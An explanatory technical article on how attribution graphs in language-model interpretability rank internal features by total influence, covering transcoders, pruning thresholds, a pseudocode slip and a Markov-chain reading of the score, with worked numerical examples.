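# Ranking the internal components of a language model by their total indirect influence on its output

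## What an attribution graph contains and why its nodes need ranking

An attribution graph maps the computation a language model uses to choose the next word after a given prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal activity, and its edges are the effects of these pieces on one another and on the output. Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their answers. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced their present form.

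Even for a short prompt, the full graph is too large to read. Researchers cut it down with a score called total influence, which sums the strength of every path from a node to the output. They keep the nodes with high scores and remove the rest, so what they learn from the graph depends on how good the score is.

### Inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through the model's layers. Each layer adds its output to the total, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

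Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern. It uses these weights to mix information from the streams at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes the activations of thousands of units, called neurons, and adds a combination of their outputs to the stream. Before the stream enters either part, a normalization step divides it by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

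### Features in place of neurons

Neurons are problematic as nodes in an attribution graph because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that each activates on several unrelated concepts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

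The usual remedy is to train an auxiliary network, a transcoder, that does the MLP's job with different parts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out the version for a single layer. If x is the input to the MLP, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc), which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec), which determines what it adds to the output. Training pushes the transcoder's output toward the MLP's and penalizes large activations, so that only a few features are active at once. People can often label a feature, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

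A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One such feature can replace a chain of nearly identical features in successive layers, which shortens paths through the graph. In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

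The case against neurons has since weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control how a model matches verbs to subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that over half of the feature activity in late layers comes from features that are close copies of single neurons. The other features vary more from one training run to the next. Transcoders are still better at fine distinctions. The best-matching feature fired on a given two-word phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Features are therefore one workable choice of parts, and a high-ranking feature may not have an exact counterpart in the model.

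### A linear copy of the model for one prompt

Replacing a model's MLPs with a transcoder gives a rough copy of the model. With Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder, the copy of an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. This is too inaccurate for studying the original, so researchers build a more accurate copy for a single prompt, called the local replacement model.

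In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) run the original model on a prompt, then build a copy that uses transcoder features in place of the MLPs. They add constants to make up for any part of the MLPs' output that the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The copy matches the original model's output exactly, but only on that prompt, because the constants and frozen values come from it.

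Even when the copy's output matches the model's, its mechanism may differ. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere. In a review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues liken the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general.

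Freezing attention is a modeling choice that makes the effects between features linear but leaves out why a head attended where it did. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, introduces a way to break down the attention computation as well.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- Token nodes hold the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. They have no incoming edges.
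- Feature nodes stand for active features, one node per feature and position. A feature that is active on three tokens gives three nodes.
- Error nodes hold the parts of the MLP outputs that the features failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so any path traced backward stops there. The joint review reports that in many cases they are so prevalent that they block the tracing of important circuits.
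- Logit nodes stand for candidate next tokens. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present in *circuit-tracer* includes the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

Once attention and normalization are frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function. Everything between the output of one feature and the input of another is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is therefore a simple product:

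direct effect of s on t = a(s) × w(s→t)

a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt. The virtual weight w(s→t) is the sum over all paths from the decoder of s to the encoder of t that pass only through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. With per-layer transcoders, if both features are on the same token and no attention head is involved, this weight is the dot product of the decoder vector of s and the encoder vector of t, up to the frozen normalization factor. The same rule applies to token and error nodes, except that their own vectors replace the activation times the decoder vector.

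The stream that reaches t is a sum of earlier outputs, and the encoder of t takes a weighted sum of that stream. The input of t before its activation function, its pre-activation h(t), is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

h(t) = Σ direct effect of s on t + bias terms

The bias terms are constants from the model and the transcoder, and they have no node in the graph.

In an invented example, feature s has activation 2 and virtual weight 0.5 on t, so it contributes 1.0 to t's pre-activation. A second feature has activation 4 and virtual weight −0.2, so it contributes −0.8. An error node contributes 0.3 and the biases contribute 0.1. These sum to a pre-activation of 0.6, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive.

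### Direct effects, indirect effects and ablation

A direct effect passes through no other node of the graph, though it may pass through attention heads, which are not nodes. An indirect effect passes through at least one other node. The distinction comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) adopted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and applied to neurons and attention heads.

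Suppose that s in the example also has a direct effect of 0.4 on a logit, and that t has a virtual weight of 0.3 on the same logit. Then s adds 0.4 directly and 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 through t. The sum, 0.7, is the signed total effect of s. If the graph were exactly linear, removing s would lower the logit by this amount.

The real test of a feature's influence is ablation, in which a researcher sets the feature to zero, or removes it in some other way, runs the model and measures what changes. In the example, setting s to zero pushes the pre-activation of t down to −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature t can lose only the 0.6 it had, so the logit falls by 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58, not 0.7. Even perfectly accurate edges can therefore give a wrong prediction of an ablation's effect.

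A component can also be replaced with a value other than zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling gives it the value it takes on another prompt. Arora and colleagues use the mean for their main tests because setting a component to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

Hanna and Ameisen used ablation to separate direct from indirect effects in the Qwen-3 open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the larger models continue with "an", and features for "accountant" are already active before the article appears. Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely in the cases that called for "an". When they repeated the test with all other features held fixed, so that only direct effects could reach the output, the drop was much smaller. A good part of the influence therefore ran through other features,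 which promote the articles themselves.

### Three meanings of "this component matters"

A component can matter because it carries a large share of the computation, because removing it changes the output, or because it helps a person reading the graph understand the behavior. A component that matters in one of these ways often matters in the others, but not necessarily.

In the article experiment, the "accountant" features carried only a small share of the total flow from the prompt to the logits. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the flow runs through nodes that detect that an article is needed and raise the logits of both "a" and "an". If so, those nodes carry a large share of the computation but don't explain why the model chose "an". The "accountant" features explain that choice, and removing them harms the model's output.

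Ablation can also understate how much a component does, because the output may change only modestly even when the component carries a large share of the effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate one attention layer, a later attention layer increases its own contribution and partly compensates. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trace such self-repair to units that are already active before the ablation. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 downstream units that these neurons could reach, 52 opposed their signal. When the experimenters weakened the signal, the opposition weakened too, so the verdict changed less than the neurons' own contribution would suggest.

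A component may be necessary but useless as an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues leave features such as "this is a math problem" out of their simplified diagrams of addition, calling them "boring" but necessary.

By construction, total influence measures only a node's share of the influence on the output within the local replacement model. Using it to predict the effect of an ablation, or to choose which features to show a reader, requires a further argument or an experiment.

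### Why nobody can do without a ranking

Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. At 235 features per token, a ten-token prompt gives 2,350 feature nodes and about 2.8 million pairs of nodes. An edge can only run from an earlier layer to a later one, and never to an earlier token. This rules out roughly half of the pairs but leaves more than a million possible edges.

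Testing every node by ablation would require one run of the model per active feature, which Hanna and colleagues say takes a lot of compute even for small models. Faster methods use one edge at a time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops all edges below a fixed size, but this can keep a strong edge into a feature that has no further effect on the answer. Ranking features by their direct edge to the logit misses those that act through other features. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the features for "Analytics" contribute mostly through intermediate features such as "say _A".

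Total influence accounts for such chains by making every edge positive, scaling each node's inputs to sum to one, and adding up all paths to the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning keeps the nodes that hold about 80% of the influence. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes remained, while a 95% threshold would have kept 236.

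The score is often used to select features before there is a complete graph to prune. Hanna and Ameisen trace inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the top 4,096. Features that score too low at this stage are excluded before anyone has examined them.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each graph as a set of hypotheses to test with ablations and similar experiments. The ranking largely determines which hypotheses get tested, so it matters whether adding up influence along all paths identifies the important components.

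## How the total influence score is computed

The calculation starts from a matrix of direct effects, with one row and one column for each node in the attribution graph. The entry in row t and column s is the direct effect of s on t, so row t lists the direct effects of every node on t, and column s lists the direct effects of s on every node.

Filling one row takes one backward pass through the model. Hanna and Ameisen place the target's encoder vector at the target's input and propagate it backward, with attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen. The edge from each earlier node to the target is the dot product of the result with that node's output vector. For a logit, they start from the token's unembedding vector, which converts the final residual stream into that token's logit, and subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector. An edge into a logit thus measures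 how much a source raises that logit relative to the average logit, so a feature that raises every logit equally gets an edge of zero.

### From signed effects to shares

Ameisen and colleagues replace every entry with its absolute value, or alternatively set the negative entries to zero. Their pseudocode takes absolute values. They then divide each row by its sum, which gives the matrix A:

A(t, s) = |direct effect of s on t| / Σ |direct effect of u on t|, summed over all sources u

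A(t, s) is the share of t's input, in absolute value, that comes from s. Feature t in the earlier example had inputs of 1.0, −0.8 and 0.3. Their absolute values sum to 2.1, so the shares are 0.476, 0.381 and 0.143. Bias terms have no node, so they get no share. The rows of token and error nodes stay at zero.

A small invented graph shows the whole calculation. It has two tokens, e1 and e2, four features, P, Q, R and M, and one logit:

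- e1 contributes +10 to P.
- P contributes +10 to Q and +10 to R.
- e2 contributes +4 to M.
- The logit receives +5 from Q, −5 from R and +2 from M.

Each feature has only one input, so that input has a share of 1. The absolute values of the logit's inputs sum to 12, so Q and R each have a share of 5/12 = 0.417, and M has a share of 2/12 = 0.167.

Without the division, multiplying edges along a path would give meaningless numbers. The path from e1 through P and Q to the logit has raw edges of 10, 10 and 5, whose product is 500, but Q adds only 5 to the logit. The product is too large because each edge already includes its source's activation, so multiplying edges counts activations more than once. Using shares avoids this. All of P's input comes from e1, all of Q's comes from P, and Q supplies 0.417 of the logit's input, so the path has a strength of 1 × 1 × 0.417 = 0.417.

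### Adding up the paths

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Matrix multiplication adds up these products for all paths of a given length. For two steps,

A²(t, s) = Σ A(t, u) × A(u, s), summed over all intermediate nodes u

which covers every route from s to t through one other node. A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. Ameisen and colleagues add all the powers to get the indirect influence matrix:

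B = A + A² + A³ + …

B(t, s) is the summed strength of all paths from s to t, including the direct edge. The logit's row of B in the example breaks down as follows:

| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.833 |
| e1 | 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Q | 0.417 | 0 | 0 | 0.417 |
| R | 0.417 | 0 | 0 | 0.417 |
| M | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
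| e2 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

P has no direct edge to the logit, so its score comes from two paths of 0.417 each, one through Q and one through R. It ties with e1 for first place, although the contributions of Q and R to the logit cancel exactly. If negative entries were set to zero instead of replaced by their absolute values, R would score 0; Q, P and e1 would each score 5/7 = 0.714; and M and e2 would each score 2/7 = 0.286.

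Ameisen and colleagues also use the separate powers to calculate a graph's average path length, weighting each length by the influence tokens have on the logit through paths of that length. In the example, e2 has an influence of 0.167 over two steps and e1 has 0.833 over three, so the average is 2.83 steps.

### Why the sum is finite

The formula for B has infinitely many terms, but almost all of them are zero. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so a path can't return to a node or have more steps than the layers allow.

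The 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues has no MLP in its first layer, so its transcoder has 17 layers of features. The longest possible path has 18 steps, running from a token through one feature in each of these layers to a logit. No path has 19 or more steps, so A¹⁹ and all higher powers of A are zero. In the small example, A⁴ is zero.

This also gives B a short closed form. Let m be the length of the longest path and I the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

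(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aᵐ) = I − Aᵐ⁺¹ = I

because all the intermediate terms cancel and Aᵐ⁺¹ is zero. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A. Subtracting I leaves only the paths with at least one step:

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This argument holds for entries of A of any size. For a graph with cycles, the sum has infinitely many terms and converges only if A is small enough in a suitable sense. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for editing the facts a model has learned, derives the same closed form but assumes that the norm of A, a measure of its size, is below one. The assumption is unnecessary because the edges in *SCAN* also run only from earlier layers to later ones.

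The small example fails this condition under the most common norms. Its largest row sum is 1, and its largest column sum is 2 because P supplies all the input to both Q and R. The closed form is still exact. The raw signed effects would also give a finite sum, so the scaling is needed only to turn effects into shares.

### From a matrix to one score per node

B covers every pair of nodes, but the ranking needs only the rows that belong to logits. Most graphs contain several, one for each likely next token. Ameisen and colleagues average these rows, weighting each by the probability of its token. If p(l) is the probability of the token with logit l, the score of a node s is

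score(s) = Σ p(l) × B(l, s), summed over all logits l

Suppose the graph has logits for two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a feature has an influence of 0.5 on the first and 0.2 on the second. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Dividing by the total weight of 0.9 would give an average of 0.4, but this would not change the ranking because every node's sum is divided by the same number. In the P-Q-R-M example, the only logit has a weight of 1, so the scores are the totals in the table.

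Because of the weighting, a feature that affects only an unlikely token gets a low score. A feature that supports all the likely tokens can get a high score without affecting the choice between them, as in the "accountant" case. Researchers can instead use the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues to trace the difference between two logits. A feature that raises both logits equally has no effect on this difference.

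The scores also follow from a simpler rule, which works backward from the output:

score(s) = Σ A(t, s) × score(t), summed over all targets t

Here the score of a logit is its token's probability. Each node passes its score to its inputs in proportion to their shares of its input. Q and R each have a score of 0.417 and get all of their input from P, so P scores 0.833. This calculation takes one sweep from the last layer to the first and needs no matrix inverse.

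### A slip in the published pseudocode

Ameisen and colleagues describe the weighted average correctly, but their pseudocode multiplies on the wrong side. Let p be the vector of weights, with each logit's entry equal to its token's probability and every other node's entry equal to zero. The score is pB, with p as a row vector, but the pseudocode computes Bp, with p as a column vector.

With targets in rows and sources in columns, B times p adds up what each node receives from the logits. The logits have no outgoing edges, so the result is zero for every node. In the example, P would score 0 instead of 0.833. The next step of the pseudocode would then divide by zero, because it divides by the sum of the scores.

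The same line appears in the pseudocode for pruning edges. There, a later line sets the scores of the logits to their probabilities, so only direct edges into logits would score above zero. The indirect paths, which are the reason for using total influence, would not be counted. Moving the weights to the left, or transposing B, corrects the line in both places.

The slip is probably confined to the printed version, because the published graphs contain many features several steps away from the output, which this pseudocode could not have selected. Circuit-tracer, which prunes with the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, probably avoids the error too. Hanna and colleagues used it to trace how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The pruned graph included features for "Texas" that lead to features for capital cities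 and then to "Austin". A program that gave every node a score of zero would not have produced this graph. Anyone implementing the algorithm from the pseudocode still needs to correct the order.

### Pruning nodes

To prune the nodes, a program sorts them by score from highest to lowest and keeps them until their combined score reaches a set share of the sum of all scores, 80% by default. This differs slightly from keeping 80% of the influence on the output, because a path counts once for every node it passes through.

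In the example, the six scores sum to 2.833. The running total is 29% of that sum after P, 59% after e1, 74% after Q and 88% after R. Hanna and Ameisen keep the smallest number of top nodes whose combined score reaches the threshold, so at 80% they would keep R and drop M.

The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues is slightly stricter. It keeps a node only if the running total, including that node, is within the threshold. It would therefore also drop R, even though R has the same score as Q. One node at the boundary makes little difference in a graph with thousands of nodes. Both versions drop M, the only feature with an uncanceled effect on the logit.

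Token e2 has the same score as M, so it also falls below the cutoff. If a program exempts tokens from pruning to keep the whole prompt visible, e2 remains but has no outgoing edges. Logits always need an exemption because they have no outgoing paths. Their scores in the ranking are therefore zero, and the rule would otherwise remove them first.

### Pruning edges

Even after this step, the remaining nodes have far too many edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues recompute A and the scores for the smaller graph, then give each edge a score of its own:

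edge score = A(t, s) × score(t)

An edge scores highly if it supplies a large share of an important node's input, but not if the node is unimportant. The program sorts the edges by this score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up 98% of the total.

Recomputing A changes the shares. With M removed from the example, Q and R each supply 0.5 of the logit's input instead of 0.417. If e2 is also removed, five edges remain. The edge from e1 to P scores 1 and the other four score 0.5 each, for a total of 3. Any four of the five edges make up at most 83% of that total, so all five are kept.

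Real graphs have many weak edges, so the edge step removes much more from them. The tenfold cut in nodes should by itself reduce the number of edges roughly 100-fold, because each edge connects two nodes. The total reduction in edges is about 500-fold, so the edge step accounts for roughly another factor of five. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

To prune the graph, Liu and colleagues instead rank the earlier nodes separately for each target, by their total influence on that target, and cut off each list at a cumulative threshold. They then remove any node that no longer contributes to another. This method keeps the main inputs of a minor feature as readily as those of a major one. The edge score of Ameisen and colleagues compares edges across the whole graph, so it favors the routes that matter most for the output.

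The documentation of circuit-tracer, by Hanna and colleagues, gives default thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. An example in their paper uses an edge threshold of 0.95. Users can change both thresholds, so two graphs of the same prompt may differ only because of the settings.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with each receiving node weighted by its influence. When they evaluate a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.

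In the example, dropping M turns 0.167 of the logit's input into error. The other 0.833 still traces back to e1, so the replacement score is 0.83. The completeness score is higher, about 0.94, because P, Q and R keep all of their input and only the logit loses some.

The two scores can differ more in real graphs. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This is probably because error nodes can take a share of the influence at every step. If each step loses 20%, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. Paths through per-layer transcoders are longer, so they would lose more.

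For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", Ameisen and colleagues published the results of four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Removing the least influential nodes reduces completeness the least, as one would expect from a ranking by influence, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep important paths in a graph small enough to read.

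These numbers measure how well the kept nodes account for one another's inputs. They can't show whether the ranking is right, because the completeness score uses the same unsigned shares and influence weights as the ranking. In the example, a graph without M gets a completeness score of 0.94, even though M is the only feature whose effect on the logit isn't canceled.

### Growing a graph that is too large to compute

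The calculation so far assumes that the full matrix is available. Computing it takes one backward pass for each active feature. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so the number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of that length. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 100-token prompt has 23,500 feature nodes and a matrix of more than 550 million entries. A 1,000-token prompt has a matrix 100 times as large.

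For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build the graph from the output backward and let the influence score decide where to go next:

1. Compute the inputs of the logits.
2. Estimate the influence of all nodes found so far. A feature whose own inputs are still unknown counts as an error node, so paths stop there.
3. Choose the most influential of these features and compute their inputs.
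4. Repeat the estimate and the choice until the graph reaches a set number of traced features.

In the example, the logit's inputs give estimates of 0.417 for Q, 0.417 for R and 0.167 for M. Tracing Q reveals P, with an estimate of 0.417. Tracing R raises P's estimate to 0.833, and tracing P reveals e1. If the limit is three features, the process ends there. M remains in the graph with its correct score, but its inputs are unknown and e2 has a score of zero.

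In 2026, Hanna and Ameisen selected their 7,500 features this way, recomputing the influence scores intermittently rather than after every feature. Attribution took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Hanna and Ameisen reason that features beyond the first 7,500 are unlikely to be important, and that tracing more would produce graphs that fit poorly in memory. The circuit-tracer documentation lists 7,500 as the default limit. At 235 active features per token, this limit would start to exclude features once a prompt is longer than about 32 tokens.

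During this process, a node's estimated influence can be too low but never too high. The estimate includes only paths whose intermediate features the program has already traced, and because all shares are positive, tracing more features can only raise it. The method is therefore weakest for features that act through many small intermediaries. Suppose that 100 features each have an influence of 0.001 and get all their input from one earlier feature. That earlier feature has a true influence of 0.1, which would put it near the top of most rankings. Its estimate stays at zero until the program traces at least one of the 100, and if the program reaches its limit tracing stronger features first, the earlier feature never enters the graph. Raising the limit reduces this risk but requires one more backward pass for each additional feature traced.

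## The score as the chance that a random walk passes through a node

The shares in each row of A are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk that starts at the logit and moves backward through the graph. From each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs with probability equal to that input's share. It stops at the first token or error node it reaches. A node's total influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

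This interpretation explains what the 80% pruning threshold is a percentage of and how the replacement and completeness scores are related.

### Absorbing Markov chains

This process is an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. A state is absorbing if the chain can't leave it. The chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and can reach one from every state, though not necessarily in one step. The other states are called transient.

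LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the example of a drunk man on a street with five corners, numbered 0 to 4. His home is at corner 0 and a bar is at corner 4, and he stays at whichever he reaches first. From corners 1, 2 and 3 he goes left or right with equal probability. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities for moves between transient states, in this case the three middle corners. The entries of Qᵏ are the probabilities of being at each corner after k steps, so adding up the powers gives the expected number of visits:

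N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

N, the chain's fundamental matrix, gives the average number of times the man visits each corner. If he starts at corner 2, he visits corners 1, 2 and 3 an average of 1, 2 and 1 times, counting the start as a visit. These numbers sum to 4, the average number of steps until he reaches his home or the bar. Multiplying N by R, the matrix of probabilities for moves from transient to absorbing states, gives the probability that he ends up at each place. From corner 1, he ends up at home with probability 3/4 and at the bar with probability 1/4.

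In an attribution graph, the logits and features are transient, and the tokens and error nodes are absorbing. The walk moves from target to source, and A is indexed in the same order, so its entries are the probabilities of each move. The feature columns of A correspond to Q, and the token and error columns correspond to R. The sum B = A + A² + … therefore contains N − I in the feature columns and NR in the token and error columns. The logit's row of B gives the expected number of visits to each feature and the probability of ending at each token or error node.

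Path strengths are probabilities too. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, find the probability of a sequence of random outcomes by multiplying the probabilities along it. For example, the chance of picking the fair one of two coins, tossing tails and then rolling a five is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/24. The strength of a path is the same kind of product, so it is the probability that a walk from the logit follows that path. The P-Q-R-M example allows three complete walks:

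| Walk | Probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| logit → Q → P → e1 | 0.417 | 3 |
| logit → R → P → e1 | 0.417 | 3 |
| logit → M → e2 | 0.167 | 2 |

### What the scores add up to

An attribution graph has no cycles, so a walk visits each node at most once, and the expected number of visits to a node equals the probability that the walk visits it. The man on the street can return to corner 2, so his two expected visits there are not a probability. P lies on two of the walks in the table, and its score is the sum of their probabilities, 0.417 + 0.417 ≈ 0.833.

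If the graph has several logits, the walk starts at one of them, chosen at random in proportion to the probabilities of their tokens. Dividing a node's score by the sum of these token probabilities gives the chance that the walk passes through that node.

Every walk ends at exactly one token or error node, so the scores of these nodes sum to one. In the example, e1 has a score of 0.833 and e2 has a score of 0.167. Programmers can quickly test their code by checking this sum. The published pseudocode, which multiplies on the wrong side, would fail the test because all its scores are zero.

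A walk can visit at most one feature per layer, so the scores of all features in a layer, across all token positions, sum to at most one. Any shortfall is the share of walks that skip the layer or end before they get that far back.

Each step of a walk lands on exactly one node, so the visit probabilities of all nodes except the logits sum to the expected number of steps. The six scores in the example sum to 2.833, which matches the expected number of steps calculated from the table (0.833 × 3 + 0.167 × 2).

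### What an 80% threshold keeps

Because the scores sum to the expected number of steps, a pruning threshold of 80% keeps 80% of the steps of an average walk. Ameisen and colleagues describe the kept nodes as responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, though only "very roughly speaking". The share of steps kept can differ greatly from the share of influence kept. In the example, P, e1 and Q account for 74% of the summed scores, but the only one of the three walks that stays entirely within them has a probability of 0.417.

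The gap arises because every node on a path gets full credit for the same flow. An eight-step path adds its strength to the scores of eight nodes, while a two-step path of equal strength adds it to two. Economists face the same double counting when they add up the output of every firm in a supply chain. In pruning, this double counting makes long paths use up more of the budget than short ones.

Suppose a logit gets 55% of its input through a chain of seven nearly identical features. The first feature gets all its input from a token, and each later one gets all its input from the one before. The other 45% comes from a feature S, which gets all its input from a second token. The seven features and their token score 0.55 each, and S and its token score 0.45 each, for a total of 5.3. The eight nodes on the chain hold 83% of that total, so an 80% threshold drops S, even though S supplies almost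 half of the logit's input.

If a single feature replaces the seven, the total falls to 2.0. That feature and its token hold only 55% of that total, and adding S brings the running total to 77.5%, so S stays in the graph. S's share of the logit's input is the same in both cases.

Chains like this occur in real graphs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, these features all collapse into features in layer 1.

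The repetition probably comes from the model itself. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially across layers. Because the normalization step divides by the stream's size, information from an early layer fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification.

The average path lengths of 2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders come from a single prompt, an analogy about capitals. The averages include only walks that end at a token. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted influence by path length over a set of prompts, and they consider shorter paths one of the most important advantages of cross-layer transcoders.

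However, the collapse can hide interactions between features. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, starting a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph wastes less of the pruning budget on duplicates but misrepresents the mechanism.

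The number of nodes a threshold keeps also depends on how concentrated the influence is. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for an image-generating diffusion model, tracing 51 features from the model's image stream and 35 from its text stream. The text graphs were smaller than the image graphs before pruning but larger after pruning at 80%. A few features held most of the influence in the image graphs, so the running total reached 80% sooner. The size of a pruned graph is therefore a poor guide to how much of the computation it covers.

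### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

replacement = Σ score(token) / (Σ score(token) + Σ score(error node))

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies the method to multi-turn conversations, defines it as the fraction of paths from tokens to logits that run entirely through features. Taken literally, this fraction is always one, because error nodes have no inputs and so can't be on a path that starts at a token. The definition works if the paths are walks that start at the logits, some of which end at error nodes.

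Completeness weights each node's share of non-error input by the node's influence. That influence is the probability that the walk visits the node, and the share of its input that comes from error nodes is the probability that the next step lands on one. Multiplying the two and adding up over all nodes with inputs, including the logits, gives the expected number of steps onto error nodes. Completeness is therefore the fraction of steps that land elsewhere:

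completeness = 1 − (expected steps onto error nodes) / (expected steps)

A walk can step onto an error node only once, because it stops there. The expected number of such steps is therefore the probability of ending at an error node, which is 1 − replacement. This links the two scores:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / (expected steps)

The example confirms the formula. If M counts as an error, the walk stops after one step with probability 0.167 and otherwise takes three steps, so it averages 2.667 steps. Completeness is 1 − 0.167 / 2.667 = 0.94, as before.

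Ameisen and colleagues say that completeness gives "partial credit", while replacement rewards complete explanations. If a walk takes four steps through features and then hits an error node, the first four steps count towards completeness, but the walk adds nothing to the replacement score.

Since every walk takes at least one step, the replacement score can't be higher than the completeness score. The graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" had a completeness score of 0.70 at the default threshold, with removed nodes counted as errors. Its replacement score was therefore at most 0.70, and if its walks averaged two steps, the replacement score was 0.40. On this prompt, a threshold of 80% kept less than 80% of the influence on the output, and probably much less.

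The formula also gives the expected number of steps in the single-prompt comparison of the two kinds of transcoder by Ameisen and colleagues. The prompt was "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone":

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.39 / 0.20 = 1.95 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.63 / 0.22 = 2.86 |

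Most of the difference comes from the length of the walks. At each step, the cross-layer graph loses 20% of its influence to error nodes, and the other graph loses 22%. If the cross-layer graph also lost 22% per step and its walks stayed the same length, its replacement score would fall only from 0.61 to 0.57. The remaining gap of 0.20 comes from the other graph's longer walks.

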